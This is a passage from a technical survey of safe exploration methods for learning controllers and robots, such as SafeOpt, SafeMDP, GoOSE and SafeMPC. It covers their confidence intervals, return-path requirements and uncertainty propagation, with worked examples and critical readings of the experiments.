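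An engineer can reasonably supply a slope limit $L$ for something like the height of the ground or the temperature of a tank. I would not count on this for a controller near the edge of instability, where safety matters most and neither the norm nor the slope is easy to defend. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number $a$ at every step. With $a = 0.9999$, a state of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps, but with $a = 1.0001$ it grows to about 22,000. A slope limit that covers both settings is so large that it forbids almost all exploration, and one taken from the stable side alone would lead the algorithm to certify the unstable setting as safe.

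### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and let the agent estimate it during the run. An agent that used the norm of the posterior mean, a natural first guess, as $B$ would be too optimistic, because that norm tends to approach the true norm from below. With exact measurements, the posterior mean is the function of smallest norm that fits the data. The true function also fits the data, so its norm must be at least as large.

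PACSBO therefore trains a neural network on artificial functions whose norms are known. The network learns to predict the norm from the posterior mean's norm and from how densely the agent has sampled. The algorithm checks this prediction against a set of random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise. If necessary, it raises the prediction until it exceeds the average norm of these functions by a margin that depends on how many there are. The guarantee assumes that the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the true function's norm.

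The 2025 method in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* replaces the average with a ranking. At each step, it generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, sorts them by norm, discards some with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as $B$. With the experiments' settings, it may discard nearly 80 functions. The neural network now only keeps the estimate from falling too low, and the proof does not depend on the network.

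This proof assumes that the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the 1,000 others. The paper describes this as essentially a Bayesian assumption, so the guarantee no longer covers every function in a class. The guarantee is also weaker because the estimate of $B$ may fail with probability 0.1 and the interval with probability 0.01. This leaves a guaranteed probability of about 89 per cent that the whole run is safe, and that figure holds only with 99 per cent confidence.

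The estimates did better in practice. On 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm twice. The researchers also tested the whole algorithm on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged walker. For each task, they trained a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, changed the environment (by adding wind for the lander, for example), and then used the algorithm to learn a constant correction to the policy's actions. It improved the reward on all six tasks without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often failed when the guessed norm was small, for instance by crashing the lander, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when it was large. The algorithm also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

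Part of this success also comes from estimating norms locally, an idea that PACSBO introduced. A function's norm over a small region can be much lower than its norm over the whole range of actions, particularly if the function varies sharply only in the unsafe part. The algorithm estimates a separate norm for each small cube around the actions it has tried, so it can explore faster where the function is smooth.

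### Replacing formulas with samples

Two later methods from the same group also rely on random samples, and the first deals with noise. The usual formulas for β assume that errors have thin tails and that one limit $R$ holds for all actions. But radar readings and network delays occasionally produce very large errors, and the noise often depends on the setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* requires only a noise model that a computer can sample from. At each step, the algorithm draws some errors from the model and takes the largest as the limit for that step's real error. At the paper's settings, 71 draws are enough for the first step with one safety function. Each limit may still fail with probability up to 0.1, and the method needs a known norm.

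In a test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the action, the standard interval led to an unsafe trial and the new one did not. But the standard method used a noise limit of $R = 0.00001$, while the real noise at action 0.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.11. The test therefore shows the danger of a wrong noise limit more than a fault in the standard formula. On a simulated robot arm, the new method ran for 200 trials without a violation.

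The second method also does not use the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* builds random functions from shapes that the designer chooses, with random weights, and adjusts each function to fit the measurements. The interval at an action runs from the lowest to the highest value these functions take there. The shapes can include steps, so the method can represent a sudden jump in the safety function, which the usual kernels rule out.

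The number of functions needed depends on how many of them touch the edge of the interval. In an example with 1,000 possible actions, the general theorem required 21,338 functions. Only a few dozen of these affected the result, and a refined theorem that accounts for this required 674.

The safety guarantee assumes that the real safety function behaves like a random draw from the designer's Gaussian process. If that model leaves out sudden jumps and the real function has one, the predicted interval will miss it. The guarantee also covers each trial separately, with a probability of at least 0.9 at the settings used. Over 20 trials, the allowed failure probabilities of 0.1 add up to 2, so they give no guarantee for the whole run. The method tuned a real pendulum for 20 trials without breaking its angle limits, but that was a single run.

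### A length scale that is too long

Even with a carefully chosen β, the confidence interval can be unreliable if a kernel parameter is wrong. The most dangerous error is a length scale that is too long, because the interval then widens too slowly away from the data.

Suppose the true safety function in the worked example is $f(x) = 2e^{-2x^2} - 1$, which equals 1 at action 0 and falls below the threshold of 0 at action 0.59. After a measurement of 1 at action 0, an agent that assumes a length scale of 1 and uses β = 2 certifies actions up to 0.46, all of which are safe. An agent that assumes a length scale of 4 certifies actions up to 1.84. At action 1 it predicts 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.26, but the true value is −0.73, more than six standard deviations lower, so even β = 5.2 would leave it outside the interval. With actions 0.2 apart, SafeOpt's next trial would be at 1.8 or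 −1.8, where the interval is widest and the true value is almost −1.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this error with Matérn kernels, using a length scale four times too long and an otherwise valid β. They report unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs. (They also report 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average.) LoSBO explored somewhat less well but stayed safe, as its proof guarantees. A length scale five times too short made both algorithms explore worse. With the right length scale, using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference, so the length scale seems to matter more than the kernel family.

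In simulated antenna tuning, *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* found that changing the length scale widened the safe region and increased exploration, but also raised the risk of choosing unsafe settings.

Fitting the length scale to the data does not protect the agent early on. Capone, Lederer and Hirche explain in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) that short and long length scales often fit a small data set about equally well, so the true length scale may be much shorter than the best-fitting one. One method for ordinary Bayesian optimisation starts with a long length scale and shortens it during the run. This method eventually finds the optimum, but it leaves the agent least protected in its first trials, when the length scale is longest.

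Capone and colleagues instead work with a range of length scales. The designer supplies a prior over them, the data narrow it down, and the method picks a shortest value $\ell'$ and a longest value $\ell''$ that enclose the true one with high probability. The agent then uses the posterior standard deviation for the shortest length scale and multiplies it by

$$\bar\beta = \sqrt{\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\ell''_i}{\ell'_i}}\;\left(\beta + \frac{2\|\mathbf{y}\|}{\sigma_n}\right),$$

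where $\beta$ is the largest value needed for any length scale in the range, $d$ is the number of settings in an action and $\|\mathbf{y}\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements. The last term allows for the posterior mean itself being different under another length scale.

The resulting interval contains the interval for every length scale in the range, but it can be very wide. If the range in the worked example is 0.5 to 2, the multiplier β rises from 2 to 44, and the agent cannot even confirm that action 0 is safe. Capone and colleagues allow a smaller last term if the posterior means differ little. Without that term the multiplier would be 4, and the agent could certify actions up to 0.11 away. If each length scale is uncertain by a factor of four, the first factor grows from 2 for one setting to 16 for four. A smaller factor is often enough for the squared exponential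 kernel. In experiments by Capone and colleagues, the bound performed significantly better than a standard Gaussian process and than one that averages over the length scales.

The method still depends on the prior. A single measurement gives no information about the length scale, so after one measurement the range comes entirely from the designer's prior beliefs. The bound from Lederer and colleagues does not solve this problem, because it takes the kernel as given. If the length scale is too long, the bound uses a standard deviation and a kernel-derived slope limit that are both too small.

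## What changes when an action moves the agent to a new state?

After each test flight, SafeOpt can load any certified settings into a drone's controller for the next one. But a rover has to drive to a spot 40 metres away to take a measurement there, and every square on the way must be safe. It then has to continue from there, and a square that is safe to stand on may have no safe exit. The rover therefore needs a safe route to the target and a safe route back, as well as a certified target.

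The Gaussian-process methods below assume that the agent knows where each action leads, or at least the probability of each outcome, but not which states or moves are safe. They build on an earlier method that doesn't use Gaussian processes, in which the agent may also be uncertain about where its actions lead.

### Requiring a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety by the return journey. Their agent has a home state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. At a random moment somebody recalls the agent, perhaps because its fuel is running low, and it switches from its exploration policy to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level $p$ if there is a return policy for which

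$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{agent gets home from } s_T)\big] \ge p,$$

where $s_T$ is the state in which the recall finds the agent, and the average covers the belief, the agent's random movements and the time of the recall.

The agent must know which way leads home, even if a way home exists in every possible environment. Suppose a canyon has one exit, equally likely to be at the north or the south end, and going to the wrong end is fatal. There is a way out in both cases, but the agent has only an even chance of choosing it. Averaging the possible environments can also overstate the agent's chance of returning. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets through, but in reality it has a 50 per cent chance of never getting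 home.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, based on the averaged model with a penalty deducted for every move whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose the way home includes one climb, which is possible with probability 0.8. The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the calculated chance of return is 0.6 instead of the true 0.8. The agent may therefore reject a policy that is safe enough, but it never accepts one that isn't if its belief is right.

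They tested the method on a simulated 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. An explorer without the safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, a rover with $p = 0.98$ learned more than twice as much about the terrain as that explorer, measured by the fall in the entropy of its height map, and one with $p = 0.70$ learned eleven times as much. Where traps are permanent, a safety condition can help an explorer learn more because it keeps the explorer moving.

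The drawback is that each step changes the belief, so the agent has to solve two planning problems again, one for the return policy and one for the exploration policy. With $p = 0.98$, this took 5.9 seconds of computation per step on a grid of 5,000 squares, or about a day for the whole run.

### SafeMDP

Turchetta and colleagues reduce this work by checking whether a state is safe separately from whether the agent can return from it. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that moves are deterministic, so action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the known state $f(s,a)$. The agent can therefore find a way back by searching a map of these moves. A Gaussian process predicts the unknown safety function.

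SafeMDP maintains a set $\hat S_t$ of states that the agent may visit. It begins with the safe seed, in which every state must have a path to every other. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough. In each round, the algorithm first applies SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule to the previous set, $\hat S_{t-1}$. This gives the set $S_t$ of states that it can certify as safe, but here they are only candidates. A candidate must also be reachable, which means that it is in $\hat S_{t-1}$ already or one move away from it. And it must be returnable: it needs a path back to $\hat S_{t-1}$, of any length, that stays inside $S_t$. The algorithm finds the returnable states by working backwards. It starts with $\hat S_{t-1}$, adds every state in $S_t$ that has a move into this set, then every state that has a move into the enlarged set, and so on until there is nothing left to add. The agent may visit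 the states that pass all three tests:

$$\hat S_t = S_t \cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1}) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat S_{t-1}).$$

The agent then picks the expander in $\hat S_t$ with the widest confidence interval, takes the shortest path to it through certified states, makes a measurement and starts the next round. A state joins the set only if the agent can safely reach it from the older members and return to them, so there is always a safe path from any member to any other.

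Turchetta and colleagues prove that, if $\beta$ is valid, every state on the agent's path is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also prove that after a finite number of measurements the agent has certified, up to a chosen accuracy, every state it could safely reach and return from.

### A safe square with no way out

Suppose three squares of a plain, A1, A2 and A3, lie in a row beside three squares of a ditch, B1, B2 and B3. The rover can drive down into the ditch from any square of the plain, but it can only climb out by a ramp from B3 to A3. It knows this layout but not where the ground is firm enough to carry it. The safety function measures firmness, the threshold is 0, and the value can change by at most 0.4 over the width of one square.

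The seed is A1, where a measurement gives a lower bound of 0.45 and an upper bound of 0.55. This certifies A2 and B1, the squares within 1.1 square widths. The rover can drive straight back from A2, so A2 joins the set. From B1 it cannot climb back to A1, and the only other exit, B2, has not been certified. SafeMDP therefore does not let the rover enter B1, even though the square itself is safe.

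A1 is no longer an expander, because even a value of 0.55 there would certify nothing new. A2 is an expander, so the rover goes there next. If each new measurement gives the same bounds as the first, exploration proceeds as follows:

| Latest measurement | Squares certified as safe | Squares the rover may enter |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A1, A2, B1 | A1, A2 |
| A2 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 | A1, A2, A3 |
| A3 | all six | all six |

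Once the third measurement certifies B3 as safe, the rover can use the whole ditch, because it can now leave B1 through B2, B3 and the ramp. If the ground at B3 had been too soft, B1 and B2 would have stayed off limits forever, although both are safe.

### When safety depends on the move

On a slope, safety depends on the move as well as the square. For example, it may be safe to drive down a bank but not back up. SafeMDP handles this by adding an extra state to the map for each move from one square to another. This state has a single exit, which leads to the destination, and it takes the move's safety value. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

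For the rover, the Gaussian process models the height of the ground, and the safety value of a move is a difference between two heights. The difference between two jointly Gaussian values is also Gaussian, with variance

$$\sigma_t^2(s) + \sigma_t^2(s') - 2k_t(s,s'),$$

where $k_t$ is the posterior covariance. Neighbouring heights are strongly correlated, so the difference is much less uncertain than either height. With the kernel that Turchetta and colleagues used (a Matérn kernel $k_{5/2}$ with a length scale of 14.5 metres), the prior standard deviation is 10 metres for a height but only 0.89 metres for the difference between adjacent squares. This is still far too uncertain to certify any one-metre move before the rover has taken measurements.

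### The simulated Mars test

The test used real terrain data for an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover started on fairly flat ground. One corner had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area, including the ground around the crater, without attempting an unsafe move or entering the crater.

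The other algorithms show what each part of SafeMDP contributes. Without the return requirement, the rover obeyed the slope limit but quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. The uncertainty-seeking explorer that drove across the crater's rim had no slope test. It checked that it could return, but its map treated every move as possible, so the check always passed. Without expanders, the rover always measured the most uncertain certified move. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

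The run did not meet the conditions of the safety theorem, which requires the bound with the constant of 300. That bound gave an interval of about 450 standard deviations in the worked example. Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed β at 2 to show that less cautious settings can be safe in practice. The interval uses the square root of β, so it extends only 1.41 standard deviations on each side. If the model is right, a move that only just passes this test has about an 8 per cent chance of being below the threshold. Setting the threshold for 25 degrees instead of the rover's limit of 30 added a margin of 11 centimetres per metre. However, they also had to tune the kernel parameters to get both safety and good exploration, and they tested only one area.

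### Exploring only what the task needs

SafeMDP tries to certify every state the rover can reach, which is wasteful if the rover only has to get to one place. To avoid this, *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration). It can be added to any algorithm that proposes targets without regard to safety.

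GoOSE maintains two sets. The pessimistic set contains the states that the agent may visit, as in SafeMDP. The optimistic set uses upper bounds instead of lower ones, so it contains every state that might still be safe, reachable and returnable. A separate algorithm proposes a target from the optimistic set. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertain states, for instance by their distance to the target through the optimistic set. It then takes measurements at the expanders that could certify the highest-ranked states. This continues until GoOSE either certifies the target or rules it out. If it rules the target out, the separate algorithm proposes a new one.

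GoOSE also makes more use of each measurement than SafeMDP does. If the bounds certify a chain of states, each on the basis of the one before it, SafeMDP adds one state to the safe set per round, while GoOSE adds the whole chain at once. The safety guarantee and the limit on the number of measurements hold for any ranking of the states, so a bad ranking slows GoOSE down without making it less safe. If every state has the same rank, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does.

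On 64 pairs of start and goal from 16 maps of Mars, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30 per cent of the measurements that SafeMDP needed, 13 per cent of the travel and 38 per cent of the computing time per iteration. However, the test was easier than a real mission in two ways. The researchers fitted the kernel to 1,000 measurements from random places on each map, as a stand-in for satellite data. They also limited the steepness of a move regardless of direction, so every safe move was also safe in reverse. The rover therefore could not get trapped, and the test hardly checked the return requirement.

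### Seeking reward as well as safety

Wachi and colleagues' 2018 algorithm searches for a high-reward policy instead of mapping the whole safe area. In the same Mars test, it needed 38 per cent of SafeMDP's measurements and less than 1 per cent of its travel cost, which the 2018 algorithm is designed to minimise. But each iteration took over five times as long, because the algorithm solves two planning problems. It also does not choose measurements to learn about safety, so it is not guaranteed to find a safe path to the goal, even if one exists.

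Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add a guarantee for reward. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, models safety and reward with separate Gaussian processes and assumes that both functions have a bounded RKHS norm. It still requires moves to be deterministic and known. Like StageOpt, it works in two stages. The agent first expands the safe set, using SafeMDP's tests for reaching and returning, and then looks for the policy with the highest total reward inside it. They prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe and ends up with a nearly optimal policy. Full expansion can waste time here too, so they also provide a version that stops expanding early and keeps both guarantees.

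### From grids to cars

A car has a speed and a turning circle, so it cannot jump from square to square and may be unable to stop before an obstacle it has just detected. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to systems that move continuously according to a known equation $\dot x = f(x,a)$, where the state $x$ can include speed and direction as well as position.

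The agent may only take a measurement at a state if it can plan a trajectory through that state. The trajectory has to start in a known safe set, stay within the certified region throughout, and end in the safe set again within a fixed time. For a car, the safe set can be all certified positions where it is standing still. The car can then return to the safe set by braking in time, without driving back to where it started.

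The agent does not have to choose the most uncertain state. Any state on such a trajectory will do, provided that its confidence interval is at least $\varepsilon$ wide. In the notation used here, the number of measurements $n^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}} \le \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is SafeOpt's limit without the number of reachable actions, so a finer grid no longer increases it. With the same noise and accuracy for which SafeOpt's limit was over 430,000 steps for 2,500 actions, the new limit is about 173 steps. Both figures assume that $\beta^2\gamma$ is only 1, which is far too low in practice.

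The guarantee of full exploration holds only if the system can get close to the edge of the certified region and still turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can only swing anticlockwise towards a hidden obstacle. By the time it is close enough to detect the obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision. Cars, wheeled robots and drones generally meet the requirement. The proof also requires a bounded norm and some technical conditions on the shape of the reachable region.

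The practical algorithm, SageMPC, replans after every measurement without first returning to the safe set. Since every plan ends in the safe set, the agent can always finish the old plan if it finds no useful new one. In 40 simulated runs with a simple wheeled robot, all versions of the method explored the whole safely reachable area, and replanning made exploration faster. A simulated car drove through a cluttered area and around a large obstacle without violating a constraint. When its goal was in an unsafe place, it stopped at the best position it could safely reach. The slowest planning step took 0.26 seconds. But the researchers drew the hidden constraints for the comparison runs from a Gaussian process, so these runs provide little evidence about what happens when the kernel is wrong. They also fixed the interval at about 1.7 standard deviations, again without using the theorem's β.

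### When the agent may not arrive where it aimed

All the Gaussian-process methods so far assume that a move ends where the agent intended. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* allows for moves that end elsewhere, as when a rover skids on sand. Its agent knows the probability of each possible outcome of a move, but not which states are safe.

When an agent on a grid can skid, a move is allowed only if every state where the agent might land is certified as safe and has a way back to the old safe set. A state has a way back if some action there has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the old safe set and no chance of taking it outside the certified states. The algorithm removes states that fail this test and then repeats the test, because each removal may leave other states without a way back. From the remaining states, the agent can keep trying after every skid, and because the grid is finite,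 it eventually gets back with probability 1.

Moldovan and Abbeel argued that a list of safe states cannot define safety when moves are random, because the risk depends on how often the agent visits a state. The grid method avoids this problem by allowing no risk of leaving the certified states, so repeated visits add no risk. It therefore rules out any move that has a chance, however small, of taking the agent outside those states.

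In continuous spaces, the method assumes Gaussian errors in movement, approximates the range of safety values over the places where the agent might land, and checks the pessimistic end of that range. It no longer guarantees a way back, so the agent can get stuck.

The researchers compared the method with a version of GoOSE that checked its next intended state and replanned if necessary:

| Simulated test | New method: reached goal | New method: unsafe | GoOSE version: reached goal | GoOSE version: unsafe |
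|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | 100% | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | 70% | 7% | 42% | 50% |
| Pushing objects, 55 trials | 76% | 0% | 36% | 51% |

In the grid trials, a move went as intended only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise took the robot to a diagonal neighbour. In about 23 per cent of the continuous runs with the new method, the robot neither reached the goal nor violated safety. Lowering β whenever the robot ran out of targets raised the success rate to 88 per cent, but also raised the violation rate to 10 per cent.

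In the third test, a robot arm had to cross a table by pushing aside objects that looked the same but differed in mass and balance. A trial was unsafe if an object tipped more than about 18 degrees. Because an object's response to a push was unknown, the method treated it as random. It used a separate Gaussian process for each object, based on the arm's position relative to that object, so that earlier measurements remained useful after the object moved. The method took the safety of the whole scene to be that of the least safe object. When the researchers assumed slightly less randomness, the success rate rose from 76 to 82 per cent, but 4 per cent of trials became unsafe.

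A real arm also pushed past weighted crisp cans in two arrangements without tipping any too far, while an arm that moved straight towards the goal knocked cans over. The model does not account for objects pushing one another, which matters on a crowded shelf. The designers must also choose the amount of randomness in advance, and the arm cannot correct this estimate from experience.

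## How is uncertainty about the dynamics carried over many steps?

SafeMDP and its successors are given the outcome of each action, or at least the probability of each possible outcome, and have to learn which states are safe. For many machines, the safe states are known and the agent has to learn the dynamics. The engineers of a balancing robot, for example, know how far it may tilt, but not exactly how far a given push will tilt it. The agent can then judge a plan only by predicting the states along the way, each from the one before.

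### One Gaussian process per state variable

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Designers usually build one with a separate Gaussian process for each state variable, which takes the state and action as input and outputs the change in that variable. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and angular velocity, and its action is a torque, so its model has two Gaussian processes with three inputs each. Every time step adds a measurement to both. Predicting the change instead of the next state gives a sensible default, because far from all data the posterior mean returns to zero and the model predicts that the state stays the same.

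Designers who have a rough physical model can improve on that default. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) write the dynamics as $h(s,a) + g(s,a)$, where $h$ is a known but inaccurate physical model and $g$ is its error. The Gaussian processes only have to learn $g$.

The formulas for the posterior mean, the posterior standard deviation and $\beta$ still apply if each unknown function has a bounded RKHS norm. They give a valid confidence interval for the next state if the agent knows the current state exactly, but after one predicted step the agent no longer knows the state exactly.

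### Two pushes on a leaning pole

Suppose the state is the tilt of a pole, which must not exceed 1.2 degrees. If the tilt is $x$ degrees and the agent applies a push $a$, the posterior mean for the next tilt is $1.2x + a$. The factor is greater than 1 because a leaning pole tends to lean further. The posterior standard deviation is 0.05 everywhere, so with $\beta = 2$ the interval extends 0.1 on each side of the mean. The pole now leans by exactly 1 degree, and the agent plans two pushes of −0.2, which should hold it there.

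After the first push, the tilt is between 0.9 and 1.1 degrees, and the agent has to allow for both ends of this range when it plans the second. From 1.1 degrees the model predicts 1.12, and its error may raise that to 1.22. From 0.9 degrees the tilt could fall to 0.78. The half-width of the interval has grown from 0.1 to 0.22, and the plan no longer meets the limit. After ten pushes the half-width would be 2.6. With a real model the interval would usually widen faster, because the posterior standard deviation rises as the state drifts away from the data.

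There are three main ways to carry the uncertainty forward, and they give different half-widths for this pole:

| Method | 1 push | 2 pushes | 5 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a Gaussian at each step | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Enclose all plausible states | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Enclose all plausible states, with planned corrections | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Draw whole candidate functions | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

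The rows for fitted Gaussians and drawn functions show two standard deviations of the predicted tilt. In the last row, each candidate function is assumed to have the same error at every tilt.

### Fitting a Gaussian at each step

Moment matching represents the uncertain state with a Gaussian distribution. At each step, it computes the mean and variance of the next state over all the states the system may be in now, then uses a Gaussian with that mean and variance for the following step. For the pole, the variance after two pushes is $1.2^2 \times 0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.0061$, so two standard deviations are 0.16.

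The best-known algorithm of this kind is PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011. It predicts the expected cost of a whole run by moment matching and adjusts the policy's parameters to lower it. PILCO became known for learning control tasks from very little data, but it has no safety constraint. SAMBA, which Alexander Cowen-Rivers and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds one by limiting the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. It also encourages the agent to visit states where the Gaussian process is uncertain.

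Moment matching is fast but gives no guarantee, because the true distribution may not resemble a Gaussian. For example, a pole that starts exactly upright may fall left or right, and the fitted Gaussian then peaks at upright, where the pole almost never is. Koller and colleagues point out that safety constraints based on such predictions leave out this approximation error and usually cover only a limited number of steps.

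Moment matching also treats the errors of successive steps as independent, although they all come from one fixed function. If the pole responds to a push more weakly than predicted at 1 degree, it will almost certainly do so at 1.05 degrees too. If the error is the same at both steps, the standard deviation after two pushes is $1.2 \times 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.11$ instead of 0.078. The chance that the tilt exceeds 1.2 degrees is then 3.5 per cent, while with moment matching it is 0.5 per cent.

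Many of these methods also limit the probability of failure separately at each step. Koller and colleagues instead require a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the system never violates a constraint.

### Enclosing every plausible state

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) introduced a method that meets this requirement. It uses an ellipsoid to enclose all the states the system could plausibly be in, because an ellipsoid is easy to shift, stretch and compare with a flat constraint such as a wall. The 2019 paper extended the method to reinforcement learning.

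Each step takes one ellipsoid and produces the next. The algorithm approximates the physical model $h$ by a straight-line function around the centre of the current ellipsoid, and this function turns the ellipsoid into another one. It then allows for everything that the approximation leaves out. For each state variable, the margin is

$$\beta\,\sigma(\bar z) + L_g\,r + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\,r^2,$$

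where $\bar z$ is the centre together with the planned action, and $r$ is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid. The first term is the Gaussian process's uncertainty at the centre. $L_g$ limits how steeply the unknown error $g$ can change, so the second term covers states away from the centre. The third covers the curvature of $h$, where $L_{\nabla h}$ limits how fast its slope can change. For the pole, if $h$ is a straight line and $g$ is constant, the new half-width is 1.2 times the old one plus 0.1, as before.

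The margins for the separate variables form a box, which the algorithm encloses in an ellipsoid. With $d$ variables, the smallest such ellipsoid extends $\sqrt d$ times as far along each axis as the box does, or twice as far with four variables. The algorithm then adds the two ellipsoids. Their sum is generally not an ellipsoid, so the algorithm has to enclose the sum in another one. Each enclosure preserves the guarantee but makes the set larger than necessary, and the excess carries over into the next step.

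The formula also needs $L_g$, the slope limit of an unknown function. The 2019 paper gives an alternative that approximates the posterior mean by a straight line as well. It needs slope limits only for the posterior mean, the posterior standard deviation and $h$, all of which a computer can evaluate.

Even so, the ellipsoids can quickly become too large to certify any plan that fixes its actions in advance. Such a plan doesn't use the new state that the agent will observe before each action. Koller and colleagues therefore plan corrections along with the actions. For the pole, the agent could commit to a push of $-0.2 - 0.7(x-1)$, which is stronger if the pole leans by more than 1 degree. Each tilt then depends on the previous one with a factor of 0.5 instead of 1.2. The half-width grows from 0.1 to 0.15 and 0.175 but never reaches 0.2, so the agent can certify this plan for any number of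 steps. In their experiments, Koller and colleagues set the strength of the corrections beforehand because optimising it along with the actions was numerically difficult.

### Planning for safety and reward at once

The resulting algorithm, SafeMPC, uses model predictive control, which means it makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the plan's first action. Every ellipsoid in the plan must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie in a region where a trusted backup policy can take over. If the algorithm finds no such plan at the next step, it continues with the previous plan.

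Koller and colleagues prove that SafeMPC meets their requirement if $\beta$ is valid and the backup policy works as assumed. They also assume that the system has no random disturbances and that the agent observes the system's state exactly, although they explain how to relax the second assumption.

Ellipsoids are less suitable for predicting reward, because they enclose unlikely states along with likely ones. Reward also often depends on a longer period than safety does. A racing driver can plan an emergency stop over a short distance, but sees the effect of steering before a bend only after leaving it. SafeMPC can therefore plan two trajectories at once, one for safety with ellipsoids and one for performance with fitted Gaussians. The two must share their first action, so the agent takes the most promising action from which it can still return to safety.

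An agent can miss rewards it could safely get if it plans for reward alone and then replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, although this is simpler than planning with the safety constraint. Suppose an agent stands at 0 on a number line, where negative numbers are unsafe, and can stay or move one step either way. It gets a reward of 2 at −1, 1 at +1 and 0 elsewhere. Without the constraint, the best action is to step left, and the nearest safe action is to stay. The agent would stay at 0 forever, although stepping right is safe and gives a reward of 1.

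In a simulated test, SafeMPC explored the dynamics of an upright pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The physical model $h$ used too low a mass and left out friction. The algorithm started with 25 measurements and made 300 more, each time choosing the most uncertain state and action from which it could certify a return to the safe region. When it planned only one step ahead, it stayed close to the safe region and soon learned little more. Planning four steps ahead worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region, which slowed exploration while data were scarce. Longer plans gathered less information than short ones at first and more later.

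The 2018 paper also ran the pendulum for 200 steps without resetting it between measurements. Adding a second trajectory for performance, defined here as the amount of information gathered, improved exploration at every planning length except a length of one step. Both papers set $\beta$ to 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative, so the experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions.

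### Drawing whole candidate functions

An agent can draw complete dynamics functions at random from the Gaussian process, which removes the need for enclosing shapes. It simulates its plan under each function and accepts the plan only if it is safe under all of them.

The agent can't store an arbitrary function in full, but it only needs the function's values at the states the simulated plan visits. It draws a value for the first step, adds it to the data as if it were an exact measurement, and uses the updated Gaussian process to draw the next value. Each candidate's later values are therefore consistent with its earlier ones. If a candidate's error is 0.04 at a tilt of 1 degree, the pole moves to 1.04 degrees, where the error will again be close to 0.04. After two pushes, the simulated tilt is about 1.09 degrees. Drawn functions thus reproduce the repeated errors that moment matching misses,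 without the excess size of the ellipsoids.

The weakness of this method is that the real dynamics may be worse than every candidate. If the real dynamics are a random draw from the same Gaussian process, and the agent fixes its plan before drawing 30 candidates, the real tilt has a 1 in 31 chance (about 3 per cent) of exceeding all 30 simulated tilts. The risk can be higher if the agent instead searches for a plan that passes under the candidates it has drawn, because that plan may work only for them.

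### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn over many episodes and choose one policy for each. A policy is safe if its expected total cost is within a budget $b$, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The algorithm, ActSafe, is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about how much it can learn.

A dynamics function is plausible if it lies within the Gaussian process's confidence intervals for every state and action. Let $J_c(\pi, f)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $f$. A practical form of the safety test accepts a policy only if it stays within budget under the worst plausible dynamics:

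$$\max_{f \text{ plausible}} J_c(\pi, f) \le b.$$

Among the policies that pass, ActSafe picks the one that could visit the most uncertain states and actions:

$$\max_{\pi \text{ safe}}\; \max_{f \text{ plausible}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

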